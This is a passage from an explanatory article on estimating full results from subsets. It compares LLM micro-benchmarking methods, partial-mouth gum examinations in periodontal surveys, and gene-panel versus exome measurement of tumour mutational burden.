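In this formula, n is the number of questions answered, v is the variance of the scores from question to question, and b is the typical error of the filled-in estimates when the researchers tested them on held-back source models. They divide v by 4 for clustered questions because they assume these give a steadier average than random ones. If v is 0.2 before that division, n is 100 and b is 3 percentage points, λ is 0.64. If the weighted average is then 70% and the filled-in estimate is 74%, the final estimate is 71.4%.

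Blending gives less protection than the difference estimator, which corrects for errors on the target model itself. The tinyBenchmarks formula instead weights the predictions based on errors on *source* models. If the filled-in estimate is 6 points too high for an unusual target model, λ therefore stays at 0.64, and about 2 of those points remain in the final estimate even if the weighted average is exactly right.

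Polo and colleagues tested these methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard (395 models and about 29,000 questions), its MMLU portion (about 14,000 questions), HELM Lite (30 models), and AlpacaEval 2.0 (100 models and 805 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge). With 100 questions per test, the best methods estimated the full score to within about 2 percentage points on average. On MMLU, the error exceeded 4 points for only one of 99 target models, an extremely weak one.

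This improved on random sampling. For a model that gets 65% of MMLU right, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.8 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take around 350 questions. But the claim dates from early 2024, and the newest target models had come out that January. The claimed error is also an average over many models, so it is not a margin of error for any single one.

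Polo and colleagues also tried holding back the most recent quarter of the models as targets instead of a random selection, which made little difference for most of the methods. They then collected 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, whose strengths were likely to be uneven. Clustering on raw right-or-wrong patterns did clearly worse on these models, while clustering on α and β did only slightly worse. They expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but solve hard ones, and advised refitting the suite from time to time with results from newer models.

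### How close two models can be

Someone choosing between two models needs to know how often a subset will identify the better one, which can't be worked out from an average error of 2 points. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, designed a measure for this, the *minimum detectable accuracy difference*. They take all pairs of target models whose scores on the full benchmark differ by, say, 3 points, count how often the subset puts the better model ahead, and repeat this for other differences in steps of half a point. The measure is the smallest difference at which the subset gets the order right at least 80% of the time, so lower is better.

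They used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | Range of model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 47 of its subjects | 10,631 | 366 | 27–76% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 470 | 10–59% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 24 difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 5,761 | 470 | 25–75% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 448 | 470 | 21–45% |

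In each of 50 trials, they split a benchmark's questions in half at random and divided the models into source and target models, with 300 source models in the main results. They chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions from one half, and in most comparisons they treated the score on that half as the full score. The methods included Anchor Points, the core of tinyBenchmarks (without the filled-in predictions), two other selection methods, and two kinds of random sampling.

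Very small subsets could separate only models that were far apart in score. With 10 questions from BIG-bench Hard, the minimum detectable difference was 16 points for tinyBenchmarks and 6 for Anchor Points, by far the best result at that size. With 10 questions from MMLU, it was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random sampling. A developer would learn almost nothing about a 2-point improvement from such a test. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, no method correctly ordered two models 2 points apart more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

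With more questions, every method improved and choosing them carefully helped less. For tinyBenchmarks on BIG-bench Hard, the measure fell from 16 points to 4 with 100 questions and to 1 with 1,000. At around 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the selection methods on the three large benchmarks, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less. On GPQA this happened at 200 questions, but that is weak evidence about random sampling, because half of GPQA is only 224 questions and any 200 of them make up nearly all of that half.

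Anchor Points went from the best method to the worst as the subsets grew. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its clusters become too uneven. When they used it to select 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the clusters contained half of all the questions. Half of the weighted score therefore depended on 100 answers. An average with such weights is at least as noisy as one from about 360 equally weighted answers, so most of the extra questions added little precision. The clusters in tinyBenchmarks were much more even, with 5% containing a single question.

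The comparisons people care about are often between similar models. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had a minimum detectable difference of 5 points or more, and 51% of the pairs of models were no more than 5 points apart. The subset would still rank many of those pairs in the same order as the full benchmark, but not reliably. With 1,000 questions, most methods could detect differences of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to rank reliably.

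A small subset can order close pairs of models no better than chance and still have a high rank correlation. Suppose 80% of the pairs on a leaderboard are far apart and 20% are close together. A subset that orders every distant pair correctly and the close ones at chance will put 10% of all pairs in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, which most readers would take as a sign of a reliable test.

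The correlation also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. With 10 questions, Anchor Points had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, yet its minimum detectable difference was about 6 points on both. The correlation was probably lower on GPQA because the models' scores spanned only 24 points there, compared with 50 on BIG-bench Hard, so far more pairs of models had close scores. Adding a few dozen very weak models to a leaderboard will raise the correlation without making the subset any better at separating the leaders. Small subsets often identify the best model correctly for the same reason. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the top one was more than 5 points ahead of two thirds of the others, but a model in the middle of the table was that far from only a third.

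Yauney and colleagues also used the second half of each benchmark to test whether the chosen questions could predict rankings on questions outside the set they came from. When they selected from a whole benchmark, the subsets predicted rankings on the unseen half almost as well as on the half used for selection. When they selected separately within each subject, the results on unseen questions were modestly worse. This is evidence that the subsets can predict rankings on new questions of the same kind, written by the same people, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of work.

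With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling did, but ranked pairs of models more reliably. This can happen if most of the error is the same for every model, since a constant error doesn't change the order.

### An error that all models share

Random sampling produces shared errors too. Suppose a maintainer draws 100 questions at random from 10,000, happens to get too many easy ones, and publishes them as the official short version. Questions that are easy for one model are mostly easy for the others, so nearly every model tested on the short version will score too high. These errors would average out over many draws, but everyone who uses the short version relies on the same draw.

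Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, calculate how large this common error tends to be. They average the errors of all M models on one subset. That average is positive if the subset is easier than the benchmark as a whole and negative if it is harder. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that every model's results have the same standard deviation σ from question to question, and that every pair of models has the same correlation. The typical size of the shared error is then

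shared error = c × σ × √(r + (1 − r)/M)

where c × σ is just the ordinary standard error for a single model. The letter r stands for the correlation *between models*, which is high when two models fail on the same questions. Ling and colleagues write it as ρ, but it is not the selection correlation ρ in Meng's identity, which relates one model's results to which questions were chosen. The two do interact. Each draw gives every model its own selection correlation, and when r is high these tend to have the same sign.

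For 100 questions out of 10,000 and models that get half of them right, c × σ is 5 points. The table gives the typical shared error for two values of r:

| Models tested on the subset | Models unrelated (r = 0) | Models alike (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 3.1 points |

Models resemble one another, which Ling and colleagues attribute to similar designs, overlapping training text, and distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another. If the 100 questions are easier or harder than the full benchmark for one model, they therefore tend to be so for others. Testing more models averages out the errors specific to each model but not this shared error, so consistent scores across 100 models do not show that the subset represents the full benchmark.

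The shared error also gives random sampling its long tail of large errors. Most draws are close to the full benchmark in difficulty and produce small errors in nearly every score, but occasionally a draw is far too easy or too hard, which makes all the scores on the leaderboard wrong together.

Their remedy, BestRand, draws many random subsets and discards the unbalanced ones. With the default settings and a target of 100 questions, it works like this:

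1. Draw a random pool of 400 questions, four times the size of the final subset, and run five existing models on it. Ling and colleagues call these the probe models.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of 100 questions from the pool, and work out the five probe scores for each of them. This requires only arithmetic on answers that are already in hand.
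4. Keep the subset whose five scores are closest to the pool averages, measured by the sum of squared differences, and test every new model on it.

The probe scores serve the same purpose as Gini and Galvani's seven controls. But BestRand chooses among random draws, so it is closer to modern balanced sampling than to their selection of Italian districts. The search still makes some questions slightly more likely to be selected than others, so the exact guarantee for a simple random draw no longer applies.

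Matching the probes removes only the part of the shared error that the probes can detect. If their scores explain half of the variation in difficulty between questions, perfect matching would reduce a shared error of 3.2 points to about 2.2. A subset that is unusually hard for new models but not for the five probes will pass the check.

Ling and colleagues compared BestRand with other methods on 70 benchmarks, including 44 text benchmarks and 10 for agents. They used five models to build each subset and tested it on 5 to 20 others, repeating random sampling and BestRand 10,000 times each. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

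| Share of benchmark kept | Text, random | Text, BestRand | Agents, random | Agents, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 13.32 | 11.94 |
| 5% | 4.60 | 3.92 | 8.22 | 7.30 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 1.56 |

BestRand's error, averaged over all the subset sizes tested, was about 16% lower than random sampling's on text benchmarks and 12% lower on agent benchmarks. Errors are larger on agent benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has 89 tasks, so a 10% subset has 9 tasks.

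The reduction in bad draws was larger, as expected from a method that targets them. Ling and colleagues defined a high error in two ways, as worse than the average random draw or as bad as the worst 30% of random draws. BestRand cut the risk of a high error by about half compared with random sampling and two competing methods. The benefit varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks models to complete descriptions of everyday situations, keeping 10% of the questions gave an average error of 1.14 points with random sampling and 0.72 with BestRand. On GPQA, the errors were 4.68 and 4.53.

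The average rank correlation with the full benchmark hardly changed, going from 0.921 to 0.922 on text and staying at 0.870 on agent benchmarks. This fits the theory, since removing an error that all the models share does not change their order. BestRand therefore adds little for ranking models, but it could help a good deal when comparing scores with a pass mark.

Ling and colleagues were testing their own method, and their comparison put Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks at some disadvantage. On text benchmarks with 20% of the questions kept, random sampling had an average error of 2.11 points, tinyBenchmarks 2.26 and Anchor Points 6.41. But tinyBenchmarks had only five source models to learn from, while its designers had used hundreds. With ten abilities in the formula, it had to estimate eleven numbers for each question from five answers. The Anchor Points figure comes from the weighted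 average, which Vivek and colleagues had proposed for ranking, not for estimating scores. When Ling and colleagues supplied up to 1,000 source models on 12 text benchmarks, the methods that learn from past results improved, and BestRand was only about as accurate as the best of them. Its clearest advantage is for evaluators with few complete records.

Such evaluators must also consider the cost of running the probes. On the text benchmarks, BestRand with 10% of the questions was about as accurate as random sampling with 13.5%, judging by how the random errors shrink as subsets grow. Each of the five probe models has to answer 40% of the benchmark, which adds up to two full runs. If a probe costs as much to run as a target model, an evaluator would have to test nearly 60 target models before BestRand became cheaper than drawing a larger random sample. On the agent benchmarks, the figure is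 closer to 80. The calculation changes if the probes' answers are already on a public leaderboard, because the search then costs almost nothing.

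## Whole-mouth gum examinations cut down to a few teeth

Dental researchers were cutting down complete records long before benchmark researchers did. Their surveys measure periodontitis, a disease in which inflammation destroys the tissue that holds teeth in place. The examiner slides a thin probe between gum and tooth and takes two readings in millimetres. Probing depth is the depth of the pocket between them. Attachment loss is how far the supporting tissue has retreated along the tooth, so it includes damage from years ago. A full examination covers six sites on every tooth except the wisdom teeth, or up to 168 sites on 28 teeth. It can take 40 minutes, according to *Multiple Imputation for Partial Recording Periodontal Examination Protocols* (Preisser, Shing and colleagues, 2023).

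Large surveys can rarely afford that, so researchers have devised shorter versions:

- A random half-mouth examination covers one upper quarter of the mouth and the diagonally opposite lower quarter, which is up to 14 teeth.
- The Ramfjord teeth are six fixed teeth (two molars, two premolars and two incisors) that the dentist Sigurd Ramfjord proposed in 1959.
- The index teeth of the Community Periodontal Index of Treatment Needs, a World Health Organization scheme, are ten fixed teeth. They include all eight molars.
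- Fixed-site examinations include every tooth but probe only two or three of its six sites.
- Random-site examinations draw a set number of sites, such as 42 or 84, from the whole mouth.

In most studies of these protocols, researchers examine each person once, in full, and compare the complete results with those from a subset of the same measurements, as with benchmark records. This can't show how well or how quickly an examiner would carry out the shorter version. Alawaji, Alshammari and Aleksejuniene (2022), in *Accuracy of Estimating Periodontitis and Its Risk Association Using Partial-Mouth Recordings*, found no published comparison of the time and resources that full and partial examinations need.

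### Why a random half of the teeth misses cases

The main result of such a survey is usually prevalence, the share of people who count as cases. Under a definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Periodontology, a person has severe periodontitis if, at sites facing a neighbouring tooth, at least two teeth have attachment loss of 6 mm or more and at least one tooth has a pocket of 5 mm or more. An examiner who looks at half the teeth may find only one badly affected tooth in a person who has two, and so miss the case.

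Suppose a simpler rule counts anyone with two or more diseased teeth as a case, and the examiner draws 14 of a person's 28 teeth at random. If the person has exactly two diseased teeth, the first has a 14 in 28 chance of being sampled. If it is sampled, the second has a 13 in 27 chance, so the examiner finds both only 24% of the time.

| Diseased teeth out of 28 | Share of all teeth | Average share of sampled teeth | Chance of counting as a case |
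|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 24% |
| 4 | 14% | 14% | 70% |
| 6 | 21% | 21% | 92% |
| 8 | 29% | 29% | 98% |

The average share of diseased teeth is unbiased in every row, as sampling theory guarantees for a random draw. But that guarantee applies to averages over sites, and a person counts as a case only if at least two teeth are diseased. Examining half as many teeth halves the expected number of diseased teeth found but leaves that threshold unchanged.

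Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 100 have two diseased teeth, 100 have four, 100 have eight, and the rest have none. The true prevalence is 30%, but the half-sample gives 19% on average. Surveying 100,000 people would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 30%. No fixed multiplier would correct it either, because the estimate would be 7% if all 300 cases had two diseased teeth and almost 30% if all of them had eight.

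If the same rule applies to both records, deleting readings cannot turn a healthy person into a case, so specificity (the share of non-cases correctly classified) stays at 100%. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the shorter examination finds, falls below 100%.

The same thing happens with any statistic that depends on finding at least one bad site, or some fixed number of them. Suppose a safety test has 50 categories of 100 prompts, and a model gives exactly one harmful answer in each category. With a random 10 prompts per category, the failure rate is still 1% on average, but only about five categories contain a failure. If passing a category requires having no harmful answers, the model's pass rate rises from 0% on the full test to about 90% just because the test is shorter. The worst score also tends to look better in a smaller sample, which is less likely to include the worst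 site.

### Half-mouths and index teeth in 640 men

Heaton, Sharma and colleagues measured this effect in *Evaluating periodontal disease misclassification mechanisms under partial-mouth recording protocols* (2018), using the full-mouth records of 640 men from the Boston area. The men were 68 years old on average and had about 21 teeth left. Under the CDC definition, 116 of them had severe periodontitis.

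| Examination | Teeth included, at most | Severe cases found | Mean attachment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mouth | 28 | 100% | 3.16 mm |
| Random half-mouth | 14 | 54% | 3.16 mm |
| Index teeth | 10 | 53% | 3.74 mm |
| Ramfjord teeth | 6 | 16% | 3.18 mm |

The half-mouth examination got the mean exactly right but missed nearly half of the severe cases. As in the example of the 28 teeth, the cases it missed were the milder ones. The men it correctly identified averaged 5.7 teeth with attachment loss of 6 mm or more, compared with 2.9 for the men it missed and 0.7 for those without severe disease.

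On average, the left and right sides of the mouth were about equally diseased. This symmetry makes the half-mouth mean more accurate, but it can make the count less accurate. If someone's only two diseased teeth are the left and right upper first molars, a diagonal half-mouth always includes exactly one of them, so the examiner misses the other.

Examining the index teeth found almost as many cases as examining half the mouth, although the men had only about six index teeth left on average, compared with ten teeth in the half-mouth. This is because molars are more prone to the disease. Choosing them is a form of purposive selection, and it overstates the average amount of disease. Suppose a person has three diseased molars and a diseased canine. An examiner who probes the ten index teeth finds the three molars, which is enough to count the person as a case. But 30% of the examined teeth are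 diseased, compared with 14% of all the teeth.

Preisser and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,680 Americans that took this approach further by selecting the 14 teeth with the most disease in the population. These teeth contained 62% to 75% of all diseased sites. If they contained half of all sites, examining only them would overstate the share of diseased sites by about a quarter to a half. The analysts ranked the teeth and tested the selection on the same records, so the 62% to 75% figure is close to a best case.

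*Methodological issues in epidemiological studies of periodontitis* (Leroy, Eaton and Savage, 2010) reports that earlier work on young adults found that examining only index teeth may understate how many people have early periodontitis while overstating how much of the mouth it affects.

The choice of sites on each tooth matters too. Heaton and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 28 sites. Probing one site on every tooth found 47% of the severe cases when the site was on the cheek side and 68% when it was on the tongue side. Probing both of these sites on half the teeth found 48% to 58%, depending on which half. Many protocols use only cheek-side sites, presumably because those are easier to reach.

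Another possible remedy is to loosen the definition of severe disease when fewer teeth are examined. Heaton and colleagues tried requiring only one site with 6 mm of attachment loss in the half-mouth data. Sensitivity rose from 54% to 77%, and specificity fell to 96%. About 27 severe cases were missed and 21 other men were wrongly included, giving a total of about 110, close to the true 116. The errors nearly cancel only because of how common severe disease was in this group. With the same error rates in a population where 5% have severe disease, the estimate would be nearly 8%.

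When they also dropped the requirement for a deep pocket, sensitivity reached 94% but specificity fell to 80%. The survey would then report about 33% with severe disease, when the true figure is 18%. Alawaji and colleagues list this version as only 1.1 points too low because they count only the true cases it found. Their table shows that about half of the men it classified as severe cases did not have severe disease.

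### Results from 14 studies

Alawaji and colleagues searched two medical databases up to May 2021 and found 14 studies that compared partial with full examinations and measured attachment loss. The studies had between 108 and 9,575 participants. For prevalence, they pooled results for two thresholds:

| Attachment loss required | True prevalence across studies | Average error in prevalence | Average sensitivity |
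|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm or more | 22% to 97% | 12.3 points too low | 81% |
| 6 mm or more | 12% to 55% | 8.9 points too low | 70% |

The error in percentage points is larger at 4 mm, even though partial examinations find a greater share of the cases, because there are more cases to miss. Neither average is much use for correcting a particular survey, because more than 95% of the variation between results reflected real differences in populations, definitions and protocols rather than chance. Many of the studies also used convenience samples or did not report how much data was missing.

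Partial examinations estimated averages over sites far more accurately. The pooled error was 0.01 mm for mean attachment loss and less than one percentage point for the share of diseased sites at either threshold. The exceptions were estimates from the index teeth and the Ramfjord teeth, which tended to be too high on both measures. Heaton and colleagues found hardly any such bias for the Ramfjord teeth, so the overestimate for those teeth may depend on the population.

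The protocols with sensitivity mostly above 80% at the 4 mm threshold were the random half-mouth, two or three fixed sites on every tooth, and 36 to 84 random sites. With the same number of readings, including every tooth usually works better than examining half the teeth more thoroughly. Alawaji and colleagues tabulate two surveys that allow a direct comparison:

| Survey and case definition | Full examination | A few sites on every tooth | More sites on half the teeth |
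|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, moderate or severe disease (56 sites) | 34.3% | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| US adults, severe disease (56 sites) | 11.8% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Brazilian adults, at least two diseased sites (84 sites) | 18.8% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Brazilian adults, at least one diseased site (84 sites) | 22.0% | 17.7% | 14.3% |

This is like Neyman's objection to the 29 Italian districts. Extra readings on a tooth already in the sample add less information than readings on a new tooth, and they can't help with a rule that requires two different teeth.

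Many researchers care less about prevalence than about whether, say, smokers are more likely to have the disease. They usually report an odds ratio, which is 2 if the odds of disease are twice as high in smokers as in others. Only three of the studies tested how partial examinations affect these ratios for diabetes, obesity and smoking, too few to pool. In the study of 6,259 Americans, the odds ratio for current smoking was 3.4 with full examinations, 3.3 with 42 random sites and 3.2 with the Ramfjord teeth. For diabetes, partial examinations lowered the ratio from 1.4 to between 1.2 and 1.3.

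A study of 431 Saudi patients was less stable. Its odds ratio for diabetes and moderate or severe disease went from 0.9 with full examinations to 1.6 with half-mouths. Both estimates had wide margins of error, so this says little about the protocol. Alawaji and colleagues conclude that partial examinations affect risk estimates only marginally, which fits the large study but rests on thin evidence. (Their table also lists an error for smoking that would make the odds ratio about two and a half times too large. The ratios printed beside it are almost identical, so this is probably a mistake.)

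Odds ratios from partial examinations may stay fairly accurate because these examinations mostly misclassify the milder cases. Heaton, Garcia and Dietrich (2018), in *Simulation study of misclassification bias in association studies employing partial-mouth protocols*, used the records of the same 640 men to simulate a second illness that gum disease makes more likely. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and compared the odds ratios from full and half-mouth examinations. For severe gum disease, the half-mouth examination changed the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0% to 30%. For moderate disease, it consistently made the effect look weaker. In the simulation, the risk of the second illness was set to rise steadily with the severity of gum disease. Missed cases therefore had a lower risk than detected cases, so they distorted the comparison group less than randomly missed cases would have.

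### The US national survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines a probability sample of Americans, and its dental results show how partial examinations can affect an official statistic. *Recent epidemiologic trends in periodontitis in the USA* (Eke, Borgnakke and Genco, 2020) describes how the survey's methods changed. From 1988 to 1994 and in 1999–2000, examiners probed two sites on each tooth in two randomly chosen quarters of the mouth. They added a third site on each tooth from 2001 to 2004, and then the gum examinations stopped.

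All of these sites were on the cheek side, and one on each tooth was in the middle, where the CDC definition doesn't count it. That left at most 14 usable sites with two sites per tooth and 28 with three, compared with 112 in a full examination. According to Preisser and colleagues, these protocols underestimated the prevalence of moderate or severe periodontitis by more than half under the CDC definition, and by 30% to 40% under a rule that required only one site past a threshold.

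NHANES resumed gum examinations in 2009, measuring six sites on every tooth, after pilot studies showed that full examinations were feasible. Eke, Dye and colleagues reported in *Prevalence of Periodontitis in Adults in the United States* that more than 47% of the 3,742 adults aged 30 and over examined in the first two years had periodontitis. From 2009 to 2014, the figure was 42.2% among 10,683 adults, including 7.8% with severe disease.

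Eke, Borgnakke and Genco say that these results can't show whether periodontitis has become more or less common, because any difference from the earlier surveys more likely reflects the new protocol. A 2026 paper, *The association between systemic immune-inflammation index and periodontitis in adults*, nevertheless pools half-mouth data from 1999–2004 with full-mouth data from 2009 onwards, and applies the CDC definition to both to make them comparable. But applying the same definition to different numbers of teeth causes the bias. The bias probably distorts the association the paper studies less than it would distort a trend over time.

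The examination protocol can also affect whether a policy target appears to be met. The US government set a goal of reducing moderate or severe periodontitis among adults aged 45 to 74 from 47.5% to 40.8%. If a later survey used an examination that missed one case in seven, the measured rate would meet this goal even if people's gums had not improved.

### Filling in the missing sites

Preisser and colleagues tried to recover full-mouth prevalence from partial examinations with multiple imputation, a standard method for handling missing data. They treated a site as diseased if its attachment loss was 3 mm or more, and proceeded in three steps:

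1. Fit a model to the examined sites. One part estimates the chance that a site is diseased from its position on the tooth, the region of the mouth, the person's age and the number of teeth they have left. The other part estimates how strongly disease at one site goes with disease at another, for example on the same tooth or on the tooth directly above or below.
2. Fill in every unexamined site as healthy or diseased by random draws from the model. Do this 25 times to produce 25 complete versions of each mouth, varying the model's estimates each time to allow for their uncertainty.
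3. Apply the full-mouth definition to each version and average the 25 prevalences. The differences between versions contribute to the margin of error.

The draws have to be random because most sites are healthy. If the researchers filled each gap with the most likely value, they would mostly add healthy values, and many cases would still miss the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on the correlations between sites. Suppose people have an average of two diseased teeth out of 28, and the rule again requires two. If each tooth has the same independent chance of disease, about 60% of people are cases. If a tenth of the population has all the disease, with 20 diseased teeth each, only 10% are cases. A model that gets the average right but spreads disease too evenly between mouths can therefore badly overestimate prevalence.

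Preisser and colleagues tested their method on full NHANES records from 3,621 people. They simulated 500 surveys for each of four protocols, which examined 28, 36, 42 or 84 random sites per person. The true prevalence was 90.2% for at least one diseased site and 83.2% for at least two. The imputed estimates were too high for every protocol, at about 95% for at least one site and between 90% and 91% for at least two.

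An error of 5 points is much smaller than the 30% to 40% underestimate from the old NHANES protocols. But with a true prevalence of 90%, the estimate could not have been more than 10 points too high. The method estimated that about 5% of people had no diseased site, roughly half of the true 9.8%. Testing it on a less common condition, such as severe disease, would show how well it works when there is more room for error.

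It also overestimated the average number of diseased sites, by 9.5% with 84 random sites and 16.2% with 28. Preisser and colleagues compare this favourably with errors of 25% to 38% for the 14 most diseased teeth, but those errors come from comparing a count on half the teeth with a count on all of them. With randomly chosen sites, scaling up the count gives an unbiased average without any model. The overestimate suggests that the model does not describe these mouths very well. The calculated variances were also 12% to 26% too low, so the margins of error would be too narrow.

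The method may be difficult to apply to older surveys. A diagonal half-mouth examination never includes both a tooth and the one directly above or below it, so its data can't be used to estimate how strongly disease in one is related to disease in the other. A survey that probed only cheek-side sites has no data on the tongue side, so the model would have to rely on an assumption about that side.

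Other researchers have tried to choose better sites instead. *Optimal Examination Sites for Periodontal Disease Evaluation* used item response theory, which tinyBenchmarks also uses, to select and weight 12 sites. It reports results almost equal to those of a protocol with more than five times as many sites. But all the patients had received active gum treatment, and Alawaji and colleagues call for further testing.

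Leroy and colleagues recommend a simpler correction, in which researchers fully examine some of the participants and compare the results. This is close to the difference estimator, with people in place of test questions. Suppose the half-mouth survey finds a prevalence of 19.3% in the town of 1,000 adults. The researchers then fully examine a random 200 of them and find 22 cases, or 11% of the 200, that the half-mouth examination missed. Adding 11 percentage points gives a corrected prevalence of 30.3%, which is close to the true 30% and doesn't depend on a model of how disease spreads through a mouth. The 200 must be a random sample of the people surveyed, because people who volunteer for 40 minutes of probing may have healthier gums than the rest.

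## Patients and tumours measured both ways

Most of the gum studies measured only the error from leaving sites out, because researchers shortened the records of full examinations instead of carrying out the short one. To include the other errors of a short procedure, researchers have to perform both procedures on the same patients or tissue. The results can then differ because of the choice of sites, poor samples, failed runs, a laboratory's software, or errors in the full procedure. Researchers who only shorten a full record can't detect errors in the full procedure, because they treat that record as correct.

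### Counting mutations with a gene panel

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that help the immune system attack a cancer. Only some patients respond, and a response is more likely when the tumour has many mutations. Tumour mutational burden is the number of acquired mutations per million bases (a megabase) of the DNA examined. A laboratory can count them across the whole exome, the roughly 30 megabases that code for proteins, or more cheaply and quickly in a panel, a selected set of genes that often covers about one megabase.

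The count can determine a patient's treatment. *Differences in tumor mutational burden assessment* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug pembrolizumab for advanced solid tumours with at least 10 mutations per megabase, whatever organ they started in.

Suppose a tumour has a true burden of 10 mutations per megabase, scattered at random. A one-megabase panel will find 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. About 46% of readings will be nine or lower, which puts the patient below the cut-off. Sequencing 30 megabases will find 300 mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 17.3, or only about 0.6 per megabase.

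For a tumour exactly at the cut-off, though, about half of all readings fall below it no matter how precise the test is. The advantage of the exome appears when the true burden is a little higher or lower:

| True burden | Chance that a one-megabase panel reads 10 or more | Chance that a 30-megabase exome does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 54% | 51% |
| 12 | 76% | over 99.9% |
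| 15 | 93% | over 99.9% |

(These figures treat a tumour's mutations as the chance result of an underlying rate. If the exome count is itself the quantity of interest, sequencing the whole exome leaves no counting error, just as running all 500 tasks of a benchmark leaves no sampling error.)

Budczies, Allgäuer and colleagues, in *Optimizing panel-based tumor mutational burden (TMB) measurement*, derived the general rule for the random error as a share of the true burden:

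relative error ≈ 1 / √(panel size × burden)

Halving the error therefore takes a panel four times as large. They tested the rule by simulating five commercial panels on the exome records of more than 10,000 tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The error shrank with panel size as the rule predicts, but it was larger than predicted for every panel. At a burden of 10, it was 35% for the largest panel (1.34 megabases) and 88% for the smallest (0.21 megabases), while random scattering would give 27% and 69%. Real mutations are not scattered evenly, so the estimate also depends on which genes are on the panel.

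### Genes chosen for their role in cancer

Panels are mostly used to find particular mutations that drive a cancer and that a drug might target. Their designers therefore favour genes that are often mutated in tumours, which makes the selection correlation positive. Budczies and colleagues found that the simulated panels typically detected about one more mutation than expected for their size.

The excess was about one mutation on both large and small panels, probably because even the small ones include the best-known cancer genes. One extra mutation therefore raises a small panel's reading more, by 4.8 mutations per megabase on the smallest panel and 0.7 on the largest. For a tumour with a true burden of 8 per megabase, it would raise the chance of a reading of 10 or more on a one-megabase panel from 28% to 41%.

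Laboratories can reduce this bias by leaving known cancer-causing mutations out of the count. In *Aligning tumor mutational burden (TMB) quantification across diagnostic platforms*, Vega, Yee and colleagues (2021) found that every panel they studied overestimated the burden relative to the exome when laboratories skipped this step. Laboratories also need to remove inherited variants, which healthy cells also carry. One way is to discard variants recorded in the general population. The strictest version, which discards a variant if anyone in the reference population carries it, gave the strongest correlation with the exome.

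### The harmonisation studies

Vega and colleagues reported for Friends of Cancer Research, an American non-profit organisation that set out to make results from different panels agree. Its *TMB Harmonization Project* page lists partners including the Food and Drug Administration, drug companies and many makers of the tests.

The project began with eleven laboratories using the same exome data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering 32 types of cancer. According to GenomeWeb's *TMB Harmonization Data Extends Concordance Findings, Tests Calibration Methods*, each laboratory kept only the regions that its own panel covers and calculated the burden with its own software. The comparison therefore included differences in software, but not in sequencing. Precision Oncology News' *TMB harmonization effort yields calibration method to correct inter assay variation* reports that most tests correlated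 strongly with the exome overall, though some results differed significantly.

For the next phase, a reference laboratory extracted DNA from real tumours and sent it to 16 laboratories, which sequenced it with their own panels while the reference laboratory sequenced the exomes. Early results covered 25 lung, bladder and stomach tumours and 15 of the laboratories. GenomeWeb reports that two laboratories consistently measured too low a burden, while the others were close to the exome value or somewhat above it. The laboratories disagreed more on tumours with a high burden.

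*Alignment of TMB measured on clinical samples* (Merino Vega, 2020) found that the relationship between panel and exome readings varied about as much between laboratories as it had in the computer simulation. This suggests that the simulation had already captured most of the disagreement between laboratories. However, all the laboratories received DNA extracted by a single laboratory, so the study could not show how much the relationship would vary if each extracted its own.

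A German-led study did include that step. In *Harmonization and Standardization of Panel-Based Tumor Mutational Burden Measurement*, Stenzinger, Endris and colleagues sent thin slices from 20 tumours to 15 centres, which used six panels between them. Most centres extracted the DNA themselves from the kind of preserved tissue that hospitals routinely keep. Of 480 planned analyses, 467 succeeded.

Four tumours gave unusually scattered readings, mainly because their DNA had degraded or the slices contained too few cancer cells. For one, the exome showed a low burden, but seven panel tests classified the burden as high and five could not produce a reading. Deleting data from a good exome record would never have produced this error, because the exome came from separate, fresh-frozen tissue.

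Panel and exome measurements placed a tumour on the same side of the cut-off in 74.9% of cases. The cut-off was 199 mutations in the exome, roughly equivalent to 10 per megabase on a panel. The figure probably understates agreement for ordinary patients, because the study included an unusually high share of tumours with intermediate burdens. However, the researchers used the same 20 tumours to work out how to convert panel readings into exome values, which makes the figure optimistic.

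They also calculated which panel reading corresponded to 199 exome mutations. That reading was between 9.4 and 11.5 per megabase for most panels, but about 7.8 for one. For another it was either 7.8 or 12.6, depending on how much weight the calculation gave to tumours with a high burden. A reading of 10 per megabase could therefore count as high on one panel and low on another.

### Readings near the cut-off

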